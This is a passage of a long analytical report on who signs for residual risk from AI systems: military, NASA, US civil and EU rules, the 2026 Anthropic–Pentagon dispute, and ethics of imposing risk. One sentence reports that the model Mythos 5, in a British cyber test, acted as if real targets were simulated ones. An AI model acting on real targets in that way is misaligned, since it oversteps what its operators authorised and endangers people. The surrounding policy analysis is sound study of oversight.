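| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
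| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

The rollover falls in cell 1D, so the risk is Serious, but little evidence supports that rating. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 truck lifetimes without a fatal rollover, five times as many as the fleet will ever have. Remote also covers a thousandfold range in the appendix's figures, so a fatal risk could grow from 1 in 900,000 to 1 in 1,100 and the same office would still sign for it.

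When engineers cannot remove a hazard, they should try remedies in a fixed order of preference. They should first try to change the design so that an accident is less likely or less severe, then add engineered safety features, then warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective gear come last, and should not be the only protection against a Catastrophic or Critical hazard. For the truck, a lower centre of gravity is better than an automatic brake, and either is better than telling the crew member to watch for ditches.

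The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the proper authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". This definition does not distinguish, as Taebi does, between what people accept and what they ought to accept. Officials need such a definition to know when the paperwork is complete, but it does not help the signatory decide whether to sign.

### When the hazard is in the software

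The Department of Defense recognised in 2012 that this method works badly for software. According to the standard, the failure probability of a single software function is hard to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Engineers therefore also rate how much control the software has, and combine that rating with severity to decide how thoroughly they must check it. For a hazard that could kill someone, the requirements are:

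| Software control category | What the software does | Minimum checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no dependable way for anyone or anything to step in | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | Same as category 1 |
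| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent backups | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no accident follows if the operator does nothing | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
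| 5. No safety impact | Has no safety role | None |

The truck's steering is in category 1 if nothing can stop a rollover once it begins. An independent brake that detects the ditch in time would move the steering to category 2, which requires the same checks as category 1.

If the project skips a required check or leaves it incomplete, it must record the software's contribution to risk at a level set by the software's category and the severity of the accident. For the truck that level is High, so the program manager must either pay for the missing work or formally ask someone to accept a High risk. The rule is good because it counts ignorance as risk, but it is awkward to apply to AI. Engineers can read the code of a steering system that learned from examples, but they can't tell much from it about what the system will do at a flooded ditch. An honest engineer might have to call the code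 analysis incomplete and record the truck's risk as High, even though the matrix alone gives Serious.

The categories also assume that people who can intervene will do so. Software that only advises is in category 4, yet in the mammography experiment even the most experienced radiologists often followed the supposed AI when it was wrong. Software whose advice people nearly always follow has more control than its category suggests. The standard may change. DeLuca's 2024 slides describe a joint working group that is reviewing it and list the Pentagon's AI office in the group's structure.

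### The officials who sign

A separate Department of Defense instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), sets who may sign for each level of risk. The program manager, who runs the project, accepts Low and Medium risks. Someone at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of related projects, accepts Serious risks. The component acquisition executive, who is in charge of buying equipment for a whole military service, accepts High risks.

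The middle office has since changed. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers, according to Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*. The services have done this in different ways:

- **Air Force.** All 17 portfolios had the new executives by 4 July 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs*. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) treats the two titles as synonymous in the service's process guide until the relevant policies change.
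- **Navy.** The U.S. Navy describes its new executives as having broader scope and authority than the old ones.
- **Army.** There are now two tiers. Kienzle (2026), in *Portfolio Acquisition Fires Activates Three Capability Program Executives (CPEs)*, describes capability program executives who work under a portfolio acquisition executive. At least one former program executive office has become a capability office, as Jamison (2026), in *Chris Manning Takes Helm of Army Intelligence & Spectrum Warfare Office*, reports.

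The portfolio acquisition executive would therefore sign for the Serious risk on the Air Force's truck. In the Army, "program executive officer-level" could plausibly mean either tier, and a project should get the answer in writing before it puts anyone in a truck. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023) specifies whom staff at one large buying centre should contact when they are unsure who may accept a risk, and requires a database of the High and Serious risks that senior officials have accepted.

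The new executives also have strong reasons to hurry. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* lets them move money and adjust a system's features to deliver on time and under budget, and the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy also calls for speed. In July 2026 the Army gave its portfolio executives the authority to release equipment to soldiers. *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the policy covers all Army programmes and is meant to keep existing safety standards. *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* (McCallum, 2026) reports that one project gained more than eight months under the streamlined process.

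An official whose career depends on fast delivery is not an ideal judge of whether a truck is too dangerous to deliver. But program executive officers had deadlines too, and an official who controls the money can pay for a better brake instead of just asking for one. How well the arrangement works depends on whether anyone outside the delivery chain can block a delivery.

### When field data raise the risk

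Suppose that after a year of near misses in heavy rain, the engineers revise their estimate from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 400. Across 600 trucks, the expected number of fatal rollovers rises from 0.3 to 1.5. The probability is now Occasional, which puts the risk in cell 1C and makes it High. The portfolio executive's signature is no longer sufficient, and the component acquisition executive has to decide whether to accept the risk.

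The rule was designed for equipment not yet in use, but the trucks are already on the road. Forbes (2015) called this an "impossible situation" in *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems*, a briefing from Air Force headquarters. Taken literally, the policy required the Air Force either to get a signature instantly or to stop using every truck.

The Air Force's solution in September 2015 was a temporary acceptance. The program manager had 24 hours to notify the component acquisition executive and the commander of the main command that used the equipment. Unless either objected, the notice put the temporary acceptance into effect, typically for several days. The manager used the time to warn units in the field and look for quick fixes, then asked for a longer acceptance while engineers studied permanent fixes. If the risk could not be reduced further, the acceptance could last for the rest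 of the system's life.

Under this procedure, silence counted as acceptance, which is hard to reconcile with ISO's definition of an "informed decision". It was still a reasonable compromise for a few days, because parking every fuel truck could endanger aircrews who needed the fuel. The procedure was weak because the program manager chose how long the interim period lasted, and some crews might drive for part of it before the warning reached them.

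According to slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association, an acceptance is also valid only for the configuration, way of operating and environment that officials examined, and they should sign for the risk as it stands when the equipment enters service, not for the lower level they hope to reach later. For example, if half the trucks still lack the new brake, the executive has to sign for the risk of trucks without it.

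### The user representative

The executive cannot accept a Serious or High risk until the user representative has formally agreed. For equipment entering service, the representative is a command or agency designated to speak for the users. For tests, it is the command or agency responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed.

According to Forbes, this is because the users will be exposed to the risk and the officials who buy the equipment will not. The representative must also hold a rank equivalent to the signer's, so if a general signs, the representative must be another general or a civilian of similar standing. A captain representing the truck crews might find it hard to refuse a general.

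This is a real veto, but the crew does not hold it. A command that needs fuel at its airfields has its own reasons to want the trucks and may tolerate a risk that a crew member would refuse. The veto protects crews less from their own commanders than from buyers who don't understand the crews' work.

The rule covers risks that come from the system itself, such as faulty steering. Operational commanders can accept operational risks, such as sending a truck along a road that might be mined, without asking acquisition officials. This exception makes sense in war, because an acquisition executive in Washington knows little about local conditions, and a commander may have ten minutes to decide whether to risk a dangerous road or let an airfield run out of fuel.

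But a commander can use the same power to keep using equipment that others have declined to accept. In Forbes's account, if the acquisition executive and the user representative did not agree to accept a High risk, nobody should use the system until the risk came down "or Operational Commanders accept risk". Only an operational commander could ground the aircraft under that command, and the acquisition executive could merely recommend it. A commander could therefore ground aircraft to protect crews from a reckless purchase, or keep crews flying after the two officials had failed to agree that the aircraft were safe enough.

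AI makes the two kinds of risk harder to separate. If the truck steers well in dry weather and badly in floods, a rollover in a flood is partly a system failure and partly the result of a decision to drive. A commander could classify the risk as operational and accept it without involving the buyers. One safeguard would be to write the known limits into the original acceptance, so that ordering the truck out in a flood is clearly a new decision with its own signatory.

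### NASA and the people who take the risk

NASA's older directive gave the exposed person a vote. In NPD 8700.1E, NASA (2008) required four things before anyone went ahead with a remaining safety risk to people:

- An independent technical authority agreed, on the merits of the engineering case.
- A safety official approved the risk as acceptable.
- The actual risk taker formally consented, along with someone suitable among that person's superiors.
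- The responsible manager accepted the risk.

The directive explains why an astronaut's or pilot's own consent was not enough. Astronauts and pilots had to volunteer, but they might be reluctant to turn down a flight that was too dangerous, so a superior had to check their decision. A pilot may worry that refusing one flight means never getting another, and a brave pilot may want to go despite the danger.

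The current directive, NPD 8700.1F (NASA, 2022), is less demanding. It calls for the consent of an authorised official who represents those exposed, unless compliance with applicable standards or policy already establishes consent. Under a companion document, NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), the official spokespersons of the risk takers, and their supervisory chain, must formally consent on their behalf. Neither document requires the astronaut's own signature.

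Employees gained some rights in return. In 2008 they could stop work they believed to be unsafe and ask a qualified person to analyse it. Since 2022 they have been able to refuse any work that would expose them to what they consider an unacceptable risk of death or serious physical harm. But failing to refuse does not by itself amount to consent in Faden and Beauchamp's sense. The employee has to speak up, possibly alone and on the day of the flight, and can do so only if they know about the risk. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers argued against launching in the cold, and nobody told the crew.

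For AI, NASA's strongest protection is probably the technical authority, an expert who does not answer to the project and can challenge a convenient risk rating before it determines who signs. In the military scheme, the engineer who documents a hazard works for the program manager. If that engineer rates the rollover Improbable instead of Remote, the risk becomes Medium, the manager may sign for it alone, and the user representative loses the veto. At NASA, the technical authority must agree that the engineering case is sound, that the manager has the power to accept the risk, and that the risk is acceptable. If the authority disagrees on any of these, the decision goes up a level.

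NASA's requirements have three other features that an operator of AI could copy:

- **One name.** Accountability for each acceptance belongs to a single individual, not to a committee. The manager signs a form that records the technical case, the assumptions and the reasons. A committee may know more than one person, but its members can each believe that someone else made the decision.
- **Hidden acceptances.** Cancelling a promised test or relaxing a requirement counts as accepting a risk, even if nobody calls it that. By this rule, a hospital that decides not to test the scan sorter on post-surgical patients has accepted a risk, and someone has to sign for it.
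- **Bought risks.** When one organisation takes delivery of another's system, the remaining risks become its own responsibility, including those that the seller has already accepted. The buyer's technical authority evaluates the case independently, so the seller's word does not settle the matter.

### Civil agencies in the United States

Most US government AI is used outside defence and space. The main rule for it is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. It does not cover national security systems.

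If the hospital belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, the scan sorter would probably count as high-impact, since the memorandum presumes that AI for diagnosing patients or assessing their risk is high-impact. The department would have to test the sorter, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train staff, provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. Someone in the agency who had no direct part in developing the sorter would review the assessment, and an identified official would sign to accept the risk.

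The memorandum requires a named person to sign for the risk, but it leaves agencies to decide whether graver risks need a more senior signatory. The same kind of signature can therefore cover a system that might delay a benefit payment and one that might delay the treatment of a blood clot.

An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a required practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to OMB. The first ground is sensible. If testing the sorter for six more months meant keeping a slower queue that harmed more patients, the delay would be the greater risk. The second ground gives an agency more discretion, because nearly every agency regards its operations as critical. The officer also has the job of promoting AI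 within the agency, and so lacks the independence that NASA requires of a technical authority.

### Europe leaves the judgment to suppliers

The EU's AI Act puts the decision further from the people exposed. Under Article 9(5), the supplier of a high-risk system must reduce risks until the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who judges this, but because the supplier is responsible for managing risk, in practice it judges its own product. Like Article 13, this rule does not apply yet.

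The Act's order of remedies is close to the Pentagon's. Suppliers must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those they cannot remove, then inform and, where appropriate, train operators. But the Act has no equivalent of the user representative. It also does not require more senior people to sign for greater risks, so a junior manager at a start-up could judge the remaining risk acceptable for a system that screens millions of job applicants.

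The practical reasons for this choice are that the supplier knows the system best and a regulator could not examine every hazard of every product. The supplier's judgement is not final, because authorities can demand the documents, impose fines, and require action against a system that endangers people, even if it complies with the Act. Medical devices such as the sorter usually also need approval from an outside certification body, but suppliers check their own compliance for most of the uses listed in Annex III.

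Critics object mainly to suppliers deciding how much risk other people should bear, and less to suppliers managing that risk. Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino made the most detailed case in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). They considered a duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" unworkable and preferred the European Parliament's proposal, which relied on reasonableness and was more open about the value judgments involved. They also argued that such judgments need civic legitimacy, both through detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and through meaningful input from the people affected. The Parliament's draft would have required risks to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, but the final Act left out "reasonably". *Acceptable Misalignment*, published three years after their paper, still found the guiding principles unsettled.

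Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the EU treats an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable, although people's trust in institutions depends on much more than that. A patient might agree that 1 wrong downgrade in 1,000 is tolerable and still distrust the process if the company selling the sorter made that judgment.

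The supplier also lacks information needed for the judgment, such as how many of a hospital's patients have had lung surgery, or whether the radiologist who does the evening check has time to do it properly. Under Article 9(5), the supplier can reasonably judge the product acceptable for its intended use. The hospital still has to judge its own use of the product, and the Article does not specify who should sign for that.

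### Who speaks for bystanders

These systems give different people a say before someone accepts a risk:

| Rules | Who accepts the risk | Who else must agree or review | Who speaks for bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military | An official whose rank rises with the risk | The user representative, for Serious and High risks | Nobody |
| NASA | One accountable manager | A technical authority, and the risk takers' spokespersons and supervisors | The head of NASA or of a NASA centre |
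| M-25-21 | An official of the agency | A reviewer inside the agency | Members of the public, if the agency consults them |
| AI Act, Article 9(5) | The supplier | Nobody, unless the product needs outside certification | Nobody |

Requiring more senior officials to sign for larger risks also gives program managers a reason to fix a fatal hazard first if they do not want to explain it to the head of acquisition. The same reluctance tempts them to rate the hazard lower, so the requirement works best alongside NASA's independent check on the rating.

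If even two of the 200 wrong downgrades that the hospital might see each year ended in an avoidable death, there would be several deaths over the scan sorter's working life. The military matrix classes that as Catastrophic and Probable (cell 1B), which is a High risk. Because a High risk needs a senior signatory, the hospital's chief executive should sign for it, not the head of radiology.

Bystanders are represented less well than crews in all of these systems. Suppose the fuel truck crosses a public road and could hit a family car. The military standard classes the family's deaths as Catastrophic, as it does the crew member's, and engineers must consider hazards to the public. But the user representative speaks for the command that wants the fuel, and the family has no representative of equal rank. NASA does assign someone to consent for the public, but when neither a centre director nor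 another agency has authority over the risk, that person is NASA's own Administrator, who also answers to the President for the mission's success.

The omission has a practical cause. The Air Force knows its truck crews and their command, whereas nobody can list the families who will drive past over the next fifteen years. Agencies can protect these people by setting limits on public risk in advance, but those limits do not give anyone a chance to object to a particular truck.

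Copying the military rule into a hospital would make this worse. Truck crews are both the users and the people at risk, but the scan sorter's users are radiologists, who suffer no physical harm when a scan waits too long. The risk falls on patients, who will never see the software. A "user representative" for the sorter would therefore give the veto to radiologists instead of patients. To give patients the protection that truck crews have, the hospital would need a patient representative who sees the error rates, has enough standing to refuse the chief executive, and does not depend on the chief executive for a job.

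## When a supplier refuses a risk its military customer would accept

The US military's rules on remaining risk give the buyer and the user a say, but not the company that made the equipment. Companies rarely ask for a say because they are paid to deliver. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use its Claude models for two purposes, partly because it thought the models were not reliable enough, and the department responded by blacklisting the company.

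### Accepting a risk before the system exists

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), which uses the name the department adopted in September 2025. According to the memorandum, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what the people responsible for it want. Several orders put this ranking into practice:

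- The department's AI office must arrange for suppliers' latest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The memorandum counts testing and certification among the possible barriers.
- Within 180 days, every new contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

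An official who signs for the risk that a self-driving fuel truck will roll over accepts one hazard in one configuration. Hegseth's ranking covers every AI system the department might buy, including systems that nobody has built. Such a general acceptance, made in advance, can't be an informed decision about a particular risk, because nobody in January could know how December's models would fail. "Imperfect alignment" could also mean a chatbot that pads its summaries or a drone that attacks an ambulance, and speed may justify accepting only the first.

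Civilian leaders are entitled to set a general attitude to risk, and soldiers may die if slow approval leaves their base without a defence against drones. The memorandum also keeps the ordinary signing levels, so an official must still accept each serious hazard, but that official now knows which answer the Secretary prefers. The signing levels come from a department instruction, so the board could apparently waive them too. The board lacks the independence of NASA's technical authority because the under secretary who runs it also supervises the AI office, and the memorandum requires that office's speed to be measured.

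Thirty days is also a short time to learn how a model fails. If one copy ran for 30 days without a failure, the rule of three would show, with 95% confidence, only that it fails less than once every ten days on average. Running a thousand copies at once would give a much better figure, provided the test conditions resembled a war. Testers could also start earlier if the supplier gave them access before release.

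### Anthropic's two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest public account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", broadly meaning attacks that kill people without a human decision. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see the department's prompts or shut down a model already on the department's systems.

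In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. The court record includes emails about the two limits between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote on 15 January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not questioning the department's expertise in running operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

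His case for the surveillance limit rested less on reliability. He warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but he also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The second argument is about what the law should forbid, and an AI company has no special authority on that question.

In the dispute over weapons, Anthropic was arguing about what its own product could do, but the court's statement of facts includes no error rate from either side. The department could not tell whether Anthropic feared one mistake in a hundred attacks or one in a million, and Anthropic could not tell what rate the department would accept. A maximum error rate for a specific task, such as telling military trucks from civilian ones in daylight, would have given them a claim to test.

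Mythos 5's conduct in the British cyber test later gave some support to Anthropic's worry, because a weapon that mistook real targets for simulated ones could kill someone.

### From refusal to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

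Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from all commercial activity with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

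Michael gave the official reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also objected that the company's leaders had questioned Claude's use in one military operation, although Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Michael later also complained that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of its limits. A commander facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company's permission. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about draft contract language, "I think we are very close here." His email is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage its own model.

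### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin considered a law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for public criticism and should have given it a chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

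On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the department under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its operation. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that Anthropic's willingness and ability to restrict what Claude would do were enough for the majority, which did not require a bad motive.

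Anthropic told the court it had no remote switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot rely on models that "remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

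The courts disagreed about why the department had acted. Lin found that it wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals court's majority noted, in an opinion excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that the department had tolerated Anthropic's views on AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 and acted only when the company refused a contract term. The courts disagreed less about the statutes, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute she applied.

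Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it. Meanwhile, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department had nearly finished moving its classified work to other suppliers.

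Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. Lin accepted that the department may choose any supplier it likes, and the appeals court ruled on the department's power to exclude one. Claude's unpredictability supported both sides' arguments. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping it out of autonomous weapons.

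### Who should judge reliability

The department's first argument is that elected officials should set defence policy. Voters choose the president, and Congress pays for the armed forces and can restrict them, but nobody elected Amodei. If the few companies that make the best models all imposed the same limit, they would in effect be setting a defence policy that no legislature had passed.

The department also knows things a supplier cannot, such as what weapons the enemy has, how often exhausted soldiers make the same mistake, and what happens if nobody fires. A system that misidentifies one target in a hundred might be intolerable in a city, but it might be safer than human gunners when a ship in open water has seconds to stop a missile. Usage limits can also cause failures. Reuters reported that the appeals court took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down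 unexpectedly" during an operation.

Anthropic's best reply is that a lawful use can still be beyond what the product can do. Driving across a desert is legal, but a carmaker who knows that the engine overheats should say so, and may refuse to sell the car for that purpose. Anthropic trained Claude and has seen it fail in ways that a customer's tests may not reveal. A company also shares the blame if it expects its product to kill the wrong people and supplies it for that use anyway. The customer's willingness to take the risk doesn't remove that blame, because other people would be killed.

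The phrase "any lawful use" implies a kind of reliability test. The laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks, so an armed force cannot lawfully use a weapon in a crowded town if the weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians. But the department would apply that test itself, and the supplier may hold some of the evidence the department needs.

The two sides' arguments conflict less than their rhetoric did. The department's authority to accept a risk does not entitle it to a particular company's help. A company that declines to help still leaves the decision with the government, as long as the government can buy elsewhere, which Hegseth said it could. A supplier that refuses on these terms should do so openly, give its reasons and keep no means of interfering later. Anthropic largely did this, but its reported offer to approve exceptions by telephone would have involved the company in individual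 operations.

When no other model can do the job, a refusal is closer to a veto, and the democratic argument against it is much stronger. The supplier also has its own interests, since its reputation suffers if its model contributes to an atrocity, while a rival can win the contract by keeping quiet about the same weakness. An independent tester with access to both the model and the military task would judge the model's error rate better than either party, but the government would still have to decide whether that rate was acceptable.

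Changing suppliers was a defensible response to the refusal. The majority thought Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude, and a military that depends on a reluctant supplier runs a risk. The wider penalties are harder to justify, because they covered contractors' dealings with Anthropic that had nothing to do with defence. They may also discourage candour, because a supplier that sees a competitor blacklisted after describing what its model can't do has a reason to be less frank about its own. The department needs frank descriptions to accept any risk knowingly.

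### Whether the department could judge for itself

If the department overrules a supplier on reliability, it needs people who can judge it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this capacity in October 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the department reported 378 uses of AI as of February. GAO reviewed a selection of these, including automatic target recognition and AI agents.

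GAO found that the office in charge of the department's responsible-AI programme had problems with staffing and collaboration. Officials have a forum for resolving such issues across the department. GAO recommended that the office define who does what in the forum and how often it meets, and that it address its own workforce needs. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out its earlier recommendations on AI.

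These findings weaken the claim that the department's own knowledge can replace the supplier's. An office with staffing problems will find it harder to examine new models within 30 days, and easier to rely on the general ranking of risks in Hegseth's memorandum. The findings do not show that any particular system is unsafe, or that officials accepted a particular risk blindly. According to the district court, the department and outside cloud companies tested each new Claude model before approving it for operations.

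### Civilians near the target

The lawsuits were between a buyer and a seller, and a family living near a target is neither. Nobody asks for its consent before a strike, and nobody can refuse on its behalf. It has to rely on the laws of war and on whatever policy the attacking force has for limiting civilian harm. Those laws require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions, and hold back if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

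The attacking force judges its own compliance with these rules, and it can do so only as well as it knows its weapons. Suppose a commander believes that a targeting system mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one, when the true rate is one in 50. The commander will expect one mistaken attack for every 20 that occur, and may sincerely judge a strike lawful on that basis. Requiring a person to approve each target helps less than it seems to, because people often follow a machine's wrong advice.

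The public text of Hegseth's memorandum does not mention civilian harm, and it refers to the laws of war only through the word "lawful". The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute, but the memorandum's wording would allow it to waive a protection for civilians that exists only as department policy.

Anthropic's limits gave foreign civilians a little protection. The surveillance limit covered only Americans. The weapons limit would have helped people anywhere, but it was a contract term that Anthropic could have given up, as it agreed to give up other terms. It also does not bind the suppliers whose models replace Claude.

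## When it is permissible to put people at risk without their consent

Most people whom an AI system might harm never agreed to its use, whether they live near a military target or wait in a hospital queue. An operator that cannot ask them all needs a justification other than their consent. Since the 1970s, philosophers have debated what that justification could be, mostly with cars, aircraft, factories and vaccines in mind.

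### Why a veto for everyone fails

If nobody could expose another person to any risk without her permission, one cautious resident could ban driving in her town. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, adds that her neighbours could forbid her to heat her house with coal, because the smoke might harm them. Everyone could block everyone else, in what he calls "a society of stalemates".

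Vetoes also conflict when every option is risky. If one patient vetoed the hospital's scan sorter and another vetoed the old first-come order, the hospital would have no permissible way to order its queue.

Hansson has also argued that informed consent is the wrong model for decisions about whole groups. Unlike a surgeon, who knows who her patient is, the planners of a factory can't list everyone it will affect or realistically give each of them a veto. Asking for consent also presents people with a finished proposal, when they might have wanted a say in the options. The hospital's patients might have preferred another radiologist to a sorter, for example. Hansson thinks consent can still suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees.

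If people had no protection against risks they hadn't consented to, a company would be allowed to put a few of them in serious danger to make life slightly easier for everyone else. A workable theory has to forbid this while still permitting driving, which also puts people at risk without their consent.

### Rights and compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked theories of rights how small a chance of killing someone must be before imposing it no longer violates her rights, if killing her would. One answer is to permit any risk below a threshold, such as one in a million. Nozick thought that believers in strict rights could not give this answer, because they hold that stealing even a pin violates its owner's rights. If no harm is too small to count, it is hard to see why some probabilities should be too small. As Hansson notes, a theory may treat a slight chance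 of a grave harm differently from a slight harm, but theories of rights provide no way to choose the threshold.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, tries to solve the puzzle by rethinking risk instead of rights. He distinguishes risk as probability from risk as a matter of what would normally happen. Roughly, a harm is a serious risk in the second sense if it would need no special explanation. If a well-maintained car's brakes fail, people look for a cause, so the driver did not impose a serious risk in this sense by setting out. This account permits driving, but it may count against partially trusted AI, because nobody needs a special explanation when a sorter known to fail once in a thousand scans fails again.

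Nozick considered permitting some risky acts if whoever performs them compensates anyone they harm. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. He did not think this could justify every act, because people would still fear assault even if they knew their attackers would compensate them. Compensation also lets the person who imposed the risk keep all the gains, whereas the two parties would have shared them if they had bargained in advance.

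Paying for damage does not always make it permissible to cause it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, imagines a rule that lets anyone point a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger once and pay for the injury. The rule would be wrong even if the payment fully compensated for the injury, because it would let people treat strangers as targets. No payment can compensate the dead, so Nozick's proposal works best for damaged property and injuries that heal, and worst for a patient who dies because her scan was delayed.

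### Adding up the benefits and harms

Cost–benefit analysis needs no threshold. In its simplest form, a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the expected harm, which is the sum of each harm's probability multiplied by its severity. Hansson gives an example where this works well. If a region can expect 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, making belts compulsory will save about 100 people a year, and the numbers are large enough that chance is unlikely to reverse the result.

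His counterexample is a gas leak in a chemical factory. The only available repairman can stop it, but he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes. The factory could instead release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if he doesn't, so sending him is the better option on this analysis. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because it would be unfair to put almost all the risk on one man. The example is difficult for Hansson too, since the ten or so neighbours who would probably die have not consented to the risk either.

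Hansson's more general complaint is that cost–benefit analysis ignores who bears the risk. A polluting factory may benefit a whole country while its neighbours bear all the danger to health and get little of the money. Defenders of the method have three replies:

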